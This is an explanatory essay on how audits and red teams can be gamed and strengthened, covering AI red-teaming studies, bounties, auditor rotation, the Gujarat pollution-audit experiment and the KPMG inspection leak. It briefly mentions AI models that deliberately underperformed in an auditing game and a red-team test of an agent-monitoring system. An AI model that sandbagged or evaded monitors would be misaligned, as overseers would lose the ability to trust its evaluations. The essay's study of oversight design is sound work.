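*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines six red-teaming exercises on AI models and 104 research papers. The study's best evidence for using red teams is that all six exercises found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

But the exercises had little else in common. Some organisations recruited members of the public, who spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers described six or seven months of testing. Some red teams looked for a specific danger, such as a threat to national security, and others for anything "harmful". Only half of the exercises led to published examples of what the testers found, and none led to a full account of the costs. Developers often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had fixed the problems.

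None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold a model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicts of interest may stop internal teams from recommending this, while external teams often lack the power to insist on it. The researchers conclude that presenting red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater".

That criticism is fair about what the public could learn. But the exercises may still have been useful, since a developer can fix a problem without cancelling a release. All six cases also date from before 2024, and companies may have done more than they published.

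A later critique, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), argues that red teams focus too much on technical flaws in models and too little on the wider system. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), describes attacking complete products instead, but accepts that some scepticism about how well red teaming works is healthy.

Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for every exercise, including what version of the model the team tested, what access and time it had, what would count as success and who would see the report. Standards bodies have since started to work on common methods:

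- ISO/IEC, a partnership of two international standards organisations, began a specification for AI red teaming in April 2025. The German standards institute's page, DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, still lists it as a project.
- ISO also lists a working draft on assessing AI systems that produce text, which covers red teaming. Singapore announced the proposal in April 2026, according to InDiplomacy (2026).
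- The security organisation behind OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) published a method with eight phases in October, with an emphasis on findings that others can reproduce.
- The US standards agency NIST (2026) published draft terminology for attacks on AI systems in November, with comments open until 18 December.

These projects should make it easier to compare how red teams work. They don't yet give the public a common format for reporting what a red team tried, what it left out and what the developer did about its findings.

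### What a clean result is worth

A red team can prove that a flaw exists by finding it, but if it finds nothing, the system may be safe or the team may have missed something. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a chatbot has a serious hidden flaw. If the red team would find such a flaw 17 per cent of the time, as Shenoy and colleagues' auditors did with planted ones, a clean result lowers that chance only to 45 per cent. If the team would find it 86 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 12 per cent.

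Seeded tests, in which known flaws are planted for the red team to find, can make a clean result more informative and help estimate how many real flaws remain. If a red team finds 10 of 20 planted flaws and six real ones, it has probably found about half of the real flaws, so about six remain unfound. That estimate is too low if the real flaws are harder to find than the planted ones.

A clean result covers only what was tested. For example, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test for the evaluation group METR. The testers had deep access, but the test covered OpenAI's monitoring only as it stood on 21 July.

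What a red team finds also depends on its time and access. In the AI Security Institute's game, the auditors ran out of time to retrain the models on every task. Later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have let them catch the second underperforming model and clear another honest one. They could expose Cedar only after they got permission to retrain it. A regulator reading a clean report therefore needs to know which tests the red team wanted to run but couldn't.

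### Paying for findings

A red team that works for a fixed fee earns the same whether or not it finds anything. A bounty pays testers for each valid finding, which rewards them for continuing to look. But a flat bounty can lead them all to pursue the same easy flaws. Suppose every finding pays $500. If an easy flaw takes two hours to find, a tester earns $250 an hour. If a search for a serious flaw takes 40 hours and succeeds half the time, the tester averages $6.25 an hour. The bounty for the serious flaw would have to be $20,000 to match the hourly rate for the easy one.

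Feffer and colleagues found a similar problem with time limits. Some testers who were short on time kept attacking a model where it was easy to get harmful answers, and left other risks unexplored. Paying only the first person to report each flaw would push testers away from easy flaws once others had claimed them. It would also make serious flaws riskier to pursue, since a tester might spend weeks on one only for someone else to report it first.

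A large bounty that nobody claims is some evidence of what an attack costs. If a company offers $20,000 to anyone who can make its chatbot explain how to produce a certain poison, and nobody claims it for a year, finding a way probably costs skilled testers more than $20,000. That follows only if enough of them knew about the offer, had the necessary access and expected to be paid. The unclaimed bounty is also little evidence about an attacker for whom success would be worth $1 million, and a tester who does find a way could sell it to that attacker instead.

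Developers and testers can game the payment rules too. A developer that decides which reports qualify can save money and avoid embarrassment by rejecting valid ones, so someone independent should hear appeals. Testers can split one flaw into five reports unless the scheme pays by underlying cause. A developer's engineers shouldn't share in bounties on their own system, because one of them could introduce a flaw for a friend to report.

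## Does rotating auditors help?

An auditor can find a false report and keep quiet about it. The auditee usually chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that reports honestly may lose the client. Some legislators have responded with rotation, a rule that ends an auditor's engagement with an auditee after a set time.

Rotation limits the income that an auditor can protect by staying silent. Suppose an audit firm earns $100,000 a year in profit from a company that would dismiss it for an honest report. With no term limit, that report could cost the firm decades of profit. Under a ten-year limit, it would cost the firm $900,000 in future profit at the first audit, and this amount would fall to zero by the last.

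A new auditor may also look more carefully. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that new inspectors of Florida restaurants reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after adjusting for how strict each inspector was. The difference arose because inspectors paid more attention on a first visit and restaurants had learned what their usual inspector cared about. They ruled out corrupt relationships as the cause.

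An auditor who expects a successor to read its old files has a reason to be careful. South Korean regulators decided to set up a body to settle disputes between old and new auditors because they expected wider rotation to produce more arguments over errors in past accounts, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Authorities to Establish Coordination Body for Auditor 'Opinion Discrepancies'*.

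The main drawback of rotation is lost knowledge. De Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies*, surveyed people involved in Dutch audits. One respondent said that only four of an auditor's nine years are balanced, because it needs the first three to understand the company and its departure overshadows the last two.

Audit firms also cut their fees to win new clients, just when the audit needs the most work. In the first year after a change of auditor, the median fee fell by 6.6 per cent for companies in Amsterdam's main share index but rose by 0.9 per cent for other Dutch listed companies. A firm that starts at a loss has to keep the client for several years to earn the money back, which gives it a reason not to upset the client early on.

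*Competition in the Audit Market* estimates that requiring American listed companies to change audit firms would cost them about $2.7 billion if the limit were ten years, and up to $5 billion if it were four. These figures measure what companies would lose by giving up the auditor they prefer. A company may prefer an auditor because it is good or because it is lenient, so part of the cost to companies could be a benefit to investors.

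### Five auditors, two of them pliable

Suppose five auditors are qualified to check a company, and two of them are pliable, meaning they will pass a false report to please the company. The company knows which two. The table covers three terms under different rules.

| Rule | Average number of terms with a pliable auditor | Chance of a pliable auditor in all three terms |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor, drawn at random, stays for all three terms | 1.2 | 40% |
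| A new random draw each term, with repeats allowed | 1.2 | 6.4% |
| A new random draw each term, but nobody serves twice in a row | 1.2 | 2.5% |
| Three different auditors, drawn at random | 1.2 | 0% |
| The company chooses, but nobody serves twice in a row | 3 | 100% |
| The company chooses three different auditors | 2 | 0% |

If no auditor may serve two terms in a row, a company that chooses its own auditors can alternate between the two pliable ones indefinitely. If a lottery chooses them under the same term limit, the company has only a 2.5 per cent chance of getting pliable auditors three times running. The rule for choosing the successor therefore matters more than the term limit. A longer ban on returning also helps, because if auditors must sit out two terms, the company needs three pliable auditors to fill every term and there are only two.

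Rotating auditors by lottery adds the threat of later discovery. It doesn't reduce the average time a company spends with a pliable auditor, which is 1.2 terms with or without rotation. Suppose a strict auditor finds any past gaming that left a trace. A company with a permanent pliable auditor can game its reports forever. If the regulator draws three different auditors, a company that starts gaming under a pliable one has a 75 per cent chance of getting a strict one next, and will certainly get one by the third term.

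If the gaming leaves no trace, the company can wait for a term with a pliable auditor and cheat then. A strict auditor in the third term can recalculate figures from the first, but can't measure exhaust that left the chimney three years earlier. Rotation therefore works best alongside records that the company can't easily alter.

### Europe's ten-year limit

Since 2016, European Union law has limited how long an audit firm can audit the same bank, insurer or listed company. De Jong and colleagues explain that the standard limit is ten years, after which the firm must stay away for four. Countries can allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. A regulator can add up to two more years in exceptional cases. Tysiac reports in *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* that the audit regulator in the United States considered compulsory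 firm rotation but dropped it after legislators objected.

The European rule lets a company choose its own auditor. The company could hire firm A for ten years, firm B for four and then firm A again, so that A audits it in ten of every 14 years.

Early evidence comes from the Netherlands, where many companies changed audit firms expecting a national law that the government later dropped. Between 2012 and 2016, 74 of 114 listed companies changed at least once. De Jong and colleagues compared the years around a change with ordinary years on seven indirect signs of a strict auditor, such as a qualified opinion or a delay in publishing the accounts.

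The researchers examined seven signs in three kinds of year, and only one sign showed a statistical link. In an auditor's last year, the odds of a profit warning or a write-down in the value of assets were about a third of those in other years. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 21 comparisons, so this may not mean that departing auditors had stopped trying.

The paper also reports that errors are more likely in first-year audits, but nobody counted them. The claim rests mainly on the survey, in which 57 per cent of about 171 respondents agreed that the risk of deficiencies was higher in the first year and 18 per cent disagreed. Some auditors shared the concern. In at least 23 per cent of first-year audits, the auditor's report listed the change of auditor among the audit's most important matters.

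### Does a new auditor look at different things?

Auditors of European listed companies have to publish the topics that needed the most attention, such as the value of a recent acquisition. In *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, Federsel (2024) used these lists to compare changing the audit firm with changing the partner at the firm who leads the audit. The data cover 6,103 annual reports from 1,542 companies in 29 countries between 2018 and 2022.

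When a company kept the same audit partner and firm, 19 per cent of the topics were new each year on average. A new partner from the same firm raised that share by about 3 percentage points, and a new firm raised it by about 18, after adjusting for factors such as company size and industry. Federsel suggests that a new partner usually inherits the firm's methods and most of the team, while a new firm brings its own.

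This shows that a new firm looks at different topics, but not that it finds more problems. New firms added 1.03 topics on average and dropped 1.12, so a company that had been gaming a measure the old firm watched might benefit from the change. The effect also appears only in the year of the change, so under a ten-year limit a company might get one fresh look in a decade.

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975 and added partner rotation in 2006. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, in *Empirical evidence*, found that changing partners appeared to improve audit quality there, but changing firms did not. They measured the quality of reported earnings and how investors reacted to them, while Federsel counted topics, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict.

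The Italian evidence on an auditor's final years also conflicts. Audit firms serve up to three terms of three years, and *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* finds that company accounts became more cautious in the last term, when the audit firm could no longer be reappointed. This fits the argument about future income.

But *Short Horizon for audit partner and audit quality* (Mazza, Azzali and colleagues, 2024) found lower audit quality when a partner could serve the client for only a short time. Italy limits audit firms to nine years with a client and partners to seven, so a partner who takes over after a full seven-year term has only two years left. Mazza and colleagues argue that such a partner has little reason to learn about the client, receives too little of the predecessor's unwritten knowledge and faces weak scrutiny from a successor.

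Both findings could be right. A firm that can't be reappointed has less reason to please the client. But a partner also has less reason to study the client with only two years left. Legislators can reduce the second problem by setting the firm and partner limits so that the last partner can serve a full term. The EU's standard limits of ten years for firms and seven for partners can leave the second partner with three years. The Netherlands limits partners to five years, so two partners can split the ten years evenly.

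### Why the studies disagree

Nobody can observe audit quality directly, because an undetected error looks the same as a correct figure. Many researchers instead examine accruals, the income and costs that a company records before any cash changes hands. They estimate how much a typical company would record and treat a large excess as a sign that the auditor let managers overstate profits. But a fast-growing company can have the same excess without overstating its profits.

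Corrections to past accounts are also ambiguous. If they increase after a change of auditor, the new auditor may have found its predecessor's mistakes, or the predecessor may have made more of them. Federsel cites two American studies of partner rotation with different findings. Kuang and colleagues (2020) found that misstatements became more likely after a change, while Laurion and colleagues (2017) found that misstatements were no more common but auditors discovered more of them.

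Studies of voluntary auditor changes can make rotation look worse than a compulsory rule would be, because a company that chooses to drop its auditor may be looking for a more lenient one. Studies of compulsory rotation also differ in what they compare it with. Horton and colleagues asked what firm rotation added to partner rotation, which is a harder test than comparing firm rotation with no rotation at all.

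The results on competition are more consistent. European legislators hoped that rotation would win work for smaller firms in a market dominated by four large ones. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* compares companies covered by the rule with private companies, with the United States and with Italy's earlier experience, and estimates that concentration fell little or not at all. In Federsel's data, 398 of the 555 changes of auditor were from one big four firm to another. Another 77 companies moved from a big four firm to a smaller one, and 37 moved the other way.

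Rotating auditors helps less when there are few firms to choose from. If a company considers only four firms, has to replace its current one and can't use another because that firm sells it consulting services, two are left. The company can then compare how strict each is likely to be as easily as it can compare their prices.

### Changing the partner, the firm or the person who chooses

Rotation can replace an individual auditor or the whole audit organisation, and the auditee may or may not choose the successor. Each version can be gamed in a different way.

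| Design | What it changes | What it leaves in place | How an auditee could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner rotation | The person in charge | The firm's methods and its income from the auditee | Press the firm to appoint a lenient partner |
| Firm rotation | The whole team | The auditee's choice of auditor | Alternate between two lenient firms |
| Overlapping panel | One auditor at a time | Colleagues who know the auditee | Win over a majority, if the majority decides |
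| Random assignment | Who chooses the auditor | The size and quality of the pool | Make the work so unpleasant that strict auditors refuse it |

The best evidence is for random assignment and comes from a reform of Italian local government. Town auditors already served three-year terms that the town could renew only once, but mayors in effect chose them. From December 2012, a government computer drew names from a list instead. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, so Vannutelli (2022, *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*) could compare towns that had switched with towns that hadn't yet. The study covers 5,603 towns and cities from 2007 to 2015.

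The lottery broke up many close relationships. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57 per cent to 1 per cent, the share who lived in the town they audited from 31 per cent to less than 1 per cent, and the share who had the same surname as a local politician from 7 per cent to 1 per cent.

Towns with a randomly chosen auditor increased their debt repayments by 9 per cent and their budget surplus by 8 per cent. They did this mainly by collecting more property tax, without raising tax rates or cutting spending. These outcomes are closer to what the national government wanted from the audits than an estimate of accruals is. But Italian town auditors also give advice, so better advice may explain part of the gain.

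The improvement began as soon as the new auditor arrived and lasted for the three-year term, so first-year inexperience did not cancel it out. Among small towns, most of the gain came from those that drew an auditor who had never audited a town. But Vannutelli also reports larger effects where auditors had more expertise, and large towns, which could draw only auditors with experience of municipal work, improved too.

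The lottery removed both the mayor's choice and any realistic hope of reappointment, so the study can't fully separate their effects. The effects were larger where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could have won a second, which suggests that the hope of reappointment had made auditors lenient. But the old term limit had not prevented this leniency on its own. False reporting also occurred under a three-year limit on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

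About 20 per cent of the auditors drawn first in Italy refused the job, most often because they lived far away. The town then had to take the next name drawn, so mayors could not choose the replacement. A regulator should watch for auditees whose auditors refuse unusually often. The reform also met opposition, and in 2019 large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

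After an accounting firm overlooked a 5.7 trillion won fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding, South Korea passed a law that let large companies choose their auditor for six years and then required them to accept one named by the government for three, according to Asia Business Daily's *Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. Companies complained that their costs rose sharply.

The evidence on audit quality there is mixed. *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020) concludes that assigning auditors may improve audits of companies that try to manage their earnings. But the country's accounting association found that companies with assigned auditors did not have the highest audit quality, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*. The association also found no difference in quality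 between letting companies choose their own auditors for six years and for nine, and proposed extending the period to nine.

An overlapping panel is meant to retain knowledge of the auditee while regularly bringing in a new reviewer. Suppose three auditors serve staggered three-year terms, so that one is replaced each year. The newcomer works with two people who already know the auditee, and those two know that the newcomer will see their files.

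If two of five auditors are pliable, a panel of three always includes at least one strict member, whoever chooses it. But a randomly drawn panel has a 30 per cent chance of including both pliable auditors, who could outvote the strict one, so each member needs the right to publish a dissent. A panel also costs more than a single auditor, although its members can divide the work and review each other's share.

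There is little direct evidence on panels, and the closest comes from audits that two partners sign. *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality* (2025) compares replacing both partners at once with replacing them at different times, and finds partial support for staggering. Those partners may share an employer, so the result is weak evidence about panels drawn from rival organisations.

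### Rotation when few auditors are qualified

Rotating auditors is harder for leading AI developers than for Italian towns. Almost 14,000 new auditors joined the Italian lottery, making up about 60 per cent of the list. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for regular outside audits of these developers, describes a small pool of technical experts, many of whom own shares in AI companies. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and those with more depended on the developers' goodwill.

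In those conditions, a term limit alone could make audits worse, because a developer could use it as an excuse to replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. A rotation rule therefore needs a minimum term as well as a maximum, and it needs to protect auditors from dismissal during their term. Italian town councils, for example, can dismiss an auditor only for breach of duty.

Changing auditors takes longer when they need deep access. If a new auditor needs six months to get security clearance and learn how a developer's systems work, that takes up half of a one-year term but only a sixth of a three-year term. Rotation also exposes a developer's secrets to more organisations. If five organisations can audit a developer and it has a different one in each of four terms, four of the five will have seen inside it, and they may work for its competitors next.

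Overlapping panels would reduce the loss of knowledge but need more people. Four developers would need 12 audit teams for panels of three, compared with four teams if each had a single lead auditor. Five organisations would have to supply more than two teams each, and most would be auditing several competitors at once.

A cheaper option is to rotate auditors more often for some parts of the audit than for others. *Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes a company's slow-changing features, such as its safety culture, from fast-changing ones, such as how its models are configured. Knowledge of the staff and decision-making stays useful longer than knowledge of one model, so a regulator could keep the same auditor for the organisation for three years and draw a new team to test the models each year.

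A rotation rule has to cover everyone who works on the audit. The proposal would let a lead auditor hire specialists, and it acknowledges that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor. A developer could then change its lead auditor every three years but keep the same subcontractor for a decade. Rotation may also achieve little if the auditors all use the same AI model to search for problems, because they would share its errors.

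A new auditor can expose its predecessor's mistakes only if it can repeat the predecessor's tests. A financial auditor can reopen old accounts, but an AI auditor can't test a model the developer has deleted. The developer would have to keep each audited version, with its filters, instructions and logs, at least until the next auditor has checked a sample of the earlier results.

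## Who checks the auditors?

Rotation replaces one auditor with another, but someone still has to notice if the new one is careless or corrupt. A regulator can send an inspector to check the auditor's work, but inspectors and their supervisors can also take bribes, skip the work or grow too friendly with the people they check.

An extra layer of checking can make gaming cheaper. Suppose a factory would have to pay an auditor $5,000 to hide a violation. The regulator then appoints an inspector who can overrule the auditor and would accept a $3,000 bribe. The factory now has to bribe only the inspector. The extra layer raises the cost of gaming only if the factory has to bribe both people, so each must be able to report a violation without the other blocking the report.

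### Auditors whom the factories chose

The most thorough test of a solution took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1995 farmers there sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the test. The state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution every year. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who sent their reports to the state's pollution board.

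*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several safeguards that the court added. Each audit team needed four qualified members and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm had to leave a plant after three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor that filed an inaccurate report.

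Plants still controlled the auditors' income. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but visiting a typical textile plant three times and analysing the samples cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. An auditor who invents readings can always charge less than one who takes them, so competition rewarded dishonest auditors. The board distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a token review.

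### What the Gujarat experiment changed

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and her co-authors worked with the board to try a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and assigned 233 of them at random to the new system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of doing the work properly.
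- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings, chosen at random, usually within a couple of weeks and always without warning. These repeat measurements are called backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

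The threat to an auditor grows with each invented result, because every plant visit has a 20 per cent chance of a backcheck. An auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have about an 89 per cent chance of a backcheck on at least one of them.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent backcheckers to plants under the old system to find out how often its auditors filed false readings. They found that 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while backcheckers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors also placed 73 per cent of plants just inside the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, but the backcheckers found only 19 per cent in that range.

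The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the gain didn't come from replacing bad firms with good ones. Some false reporting probably continued, since auditors in the new system still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just inside the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks.

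The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the experiment, reports a fall of 28 per cent.

The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of this reduction, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This pattern fits the way the board used its powers, because an honest report put the dirtiest plants at most risk of being shut down. The board threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where it found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where the reading was less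 than 1.5 times the limit.

The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, which is on the edge of statistical significance. Duflo and her co-authors think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but this estimate depends on strong assumptions about how much harm the pollution does.

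### Which part of the package worked?

The researchers tested the four parts together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the backchecks or the bonus.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Backchecks would do little if a plant could still reward a lenient auditor with another contract. Without backchecks, auditors could take a higher fee and still invent readings. Random assignment wouldn't help if the fee were too low to pay for the samples.

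When the bonus began, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus made reports more honest. But auditors had already been reporting more pollution in the first year, when nobody had announced a penalty for inaccurate work. The bonus also looks too small to explain the more honest reporting by itself. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than the usual practice, while the gap between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500 rupees. Auditors probably also feared losing future work.

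The experiment also tested more frequent inspections by the government. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer account written for 3ie, reports that retired officials increased visits to some plants from about two a year to four. The board cited those plants for more violations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The analysis was preliminary, and the difference between this result and the 0.21 standard deviation reduction from better audits could be due to chance.

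### Does it matter who pays?

Evidence from credit ratings suggests that who pays can affect the result. Duflo's team cites a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

But an auditee can pay for its audit without controlling the auditor. When Gujarat later adopted part of the new system, it made plants pay a fixed price for their audits and used software to choose the auditors. A plant therefore can't offer more for a favorable report, refuse to pay for an unfavorable one or switch auditors.

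Taking away one of a company's powers over its auditor leaves the others in place. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement that required credit-rating agencies to collect their fees upfront. A company could no longer withhold payment if it disliked its rating, but it could still choose the agency it expected to give the highest rating.

### What happened to the reform

The board's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but it also needed the court's approval, which came in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the state would assign auditors at random and have someone double-check their work. The random assignment went ahead, but when 3ie followed up in 2019, the on-site backchecks had not begun, and officials were reading the auditors' reports instead.

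A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have resisted. Pollution regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the system but changed nothing.

Gujarat therefore dropped the part that let the regulator check whether auditors were being honest. No one has repeated the experiment on the version that remained. However, *Other important issues*, a chapter in a 2022 report by India's national auditor (CAG) on air pollution in the state, examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six included a figure for the plant's total emissions, and five of those figures were wrong. Some readings didn't match those from the board's inspections or from automatic monitors at the plants.

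A mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor lied, since a plant's emissions change from day to day. Backchecks soon after each audit would have helped to show which was the cause, but the board was already stretched. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the samples it analysed each year fell from about two per permit to fewer than one. The number of permits it had granted under the main pollution laws rose from 9,251 to 30,964, while annual samples rose only from 19,567 to 24,542.

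In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits, which call for assigning auditors at random. The rules also let a project's owner commission an audit, and they leave fees to later guidelines. A new agency must monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties don't mention unannounced repeat measurements. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report is final, so a factory that wants to hide its pollution may need to corrupt only the official.

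Officials are also scarce. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts on India's state pollution boards were vacant. The shortage is a reason to use private auditors, but it leaves fewer people to check them.

### Paying a monitor to find planted violations

A backcheck needs a second person to repeat the measurement. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for the quality of the monitoring. The employer occasionally arranges a violation in secret and pays the monitor for reporting it.

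*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, explains the idea with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills. He can skip the count if she pays him a fixed wage, or invent mismatches if she pays him for each one he reports. So Ann sometimes takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report she will pay for.

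Suppose counting costs Bob $10 worth of effort, and Ann takes money one night in ten. If Ann paid the same for every right answer, Bob could report no mismatch every night and be right 90 per cent of the time. Counting would raise his chance of being paid by only ten percentage points, so Ann would have to pay $100 a night to make counting worth his effort.

Rahman's contract costs much less because it pays more for the rarer answer. If p is the chance that Ann takes money, the payments are:

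Payment for correctly reporting no mismatch = cost of counting ÷ (1 − p)

Payment for correctly reporting a mismatch = cost of counting ÷ p

Here that means $11.11 on an ordinary night and $100 on a night when Ann has taken money. If Bob always gives the same answer without counting, he earns $10 a night on average, whichever answer he picks. If he counts, he earns $20 on average, or $10 after subtracting his effort. Slightly higher payments make counting his best choice, and Ann pays about $20 a night instead of $100.

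The rarer the planted violations, the larger the reward has to be. If Ann took money one night in 100, she would have to pay Bob $1,000 for reporting it. Planting violations more often reduces the reward needed but may do more harm. A regulator that secretly asked a factory to switch off its filters would cause pollution to test an auditor. Rahman suggests using harmless acts instead, such as having a worker change the colour of his socks. The equivalent for a factory might be a harmless tracer in its waste water.

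Police forces have used similar tests. Rahman cites a study of American departments whose internal investigators dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand in the wallets with all the money. The covert tests of airport screeners work similarly, although regulators often use them to measure skill rather than to set pay.

Rahman also argues that the chain of monitors doesn't have to go on forever. If an auditor's shortcut produces reports that nobody could tell apart from careful ones, whatever the factory does, then those reports reveal violations just as reliably, and the regulator has no reason to prevent the shortcut. The regulator needs to deter only the shortcuts that make reports worse, which it can do by paying for accuracy.

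Rahman acknowledges one of the contract's two practical weaknesses, which is that the factory could tell the auditor when the regulator has asked it to break a rule. The factory and the auditor could then split the reward without doing any work.

The other weakness is that auditors lose pay for honestly reporting violations the regulator didn't plant. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann has taken nothing, Bob loses his pay by reporting it. This problem doesn't arise in Rahman's model, where the right payments give the workers no reason to misbehave. A real regulator would have to pay auditors for genuine violations as well as planted ones. It would then need someone trustworthy to run backchecks and confirm which reports were genuine.

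### Why bribery can defeat a long chain

The contract for Bob assumes that nobody makes secret deals. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies what happens when people do. In the model, a checker can accuse someone of breaking a rule, a second checker can accuse the first of making the accusation up, and so on. Everyone cares only about money, and anyone who is caught can bribe the person who caught them.

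Suppose the original offence carries a fine of $1,000. The checker who discovers it needs a reward of at least $1,000 for reporting it, because otherwise the offender could offer more for silence. But that reward also tempts the checker to invent an offence without investigating. If the next checker would expose a false report half the time, the fine for making one has to be at least $2,000. The next checker needs a reward of at least $2,000 to resist a bribe. The amounts double at every step, so the eleventh checker's reward exceeds $1 million.

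Strulovici proves that checking in such a chain cannot be both honest and resistant to bribery if investigations sometimes fail and rewards have any upper limit. Arranging the checkers in a circle, so that the first offender also checks the last checker, doesn't obviously help. Each person then has some indirect power over their own checker, which makes it easier for them all to agree to keep quiet.

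This is a strong result, but not all real checkers fit its assumptions. Some are honest and could report an auditor who offers them a bribe. A deal is also harder to arrange if the auditor doesn't know who will do the backcheck. That protection can weaken over time. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results in Gujarat might have weakened over a longer period if backcheckers had begun to collude with auditors. A regulator can slow the growth of collusion by drawing backcheckers from a large pool and changing them often.

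### Official inspectors and the KPMG leak

In finance, an official body usually inspects the auditors. After accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the United States. The board decides who may audit listed companies, inspects samples of auditors' work and can fine them. Listed companies pay most of its costs through a compulsory fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, oversees the board.

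Some of the best evidence that these inspections help comes from foreign companies listed in the United States, because some governments refused to let the board inspect auditors on their territory. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it couldn't. Those it could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. These measures are indirect, like the ones that make studies of rotation hard to interpret, and countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways.

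Inspections also give audit firms a metric of their own to game. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had a poor record in PCAOB inspections. According to an SEC order from June 2019, it hired people from the PCAOB, and senior staff then obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. The firm reviewed those audits again and revised some working papers after it had issued its audit reports. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty.

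An inspection is almost worthless if the firm knows in advance which audits will be inspected. If inspectors choose 50 of its 1,000 audits, the firm can tidy those 50 files, and the inspectors will learn nothing about the other 950. KPMG learned of the leak in early 2017 from someone inside the firm and reported it to the authorities. The inspectors had not detected it from the firm's results.

A regulator can make such leaks harder by letting fewer people see the full list and by choosing some audits at the last minute. It can also make inspectors wait before they work for a firm they inspected, because an inspector who hopes for a job there has a reason to favor the firm. But a long wait may discourage experienced people from becoming inspectors.

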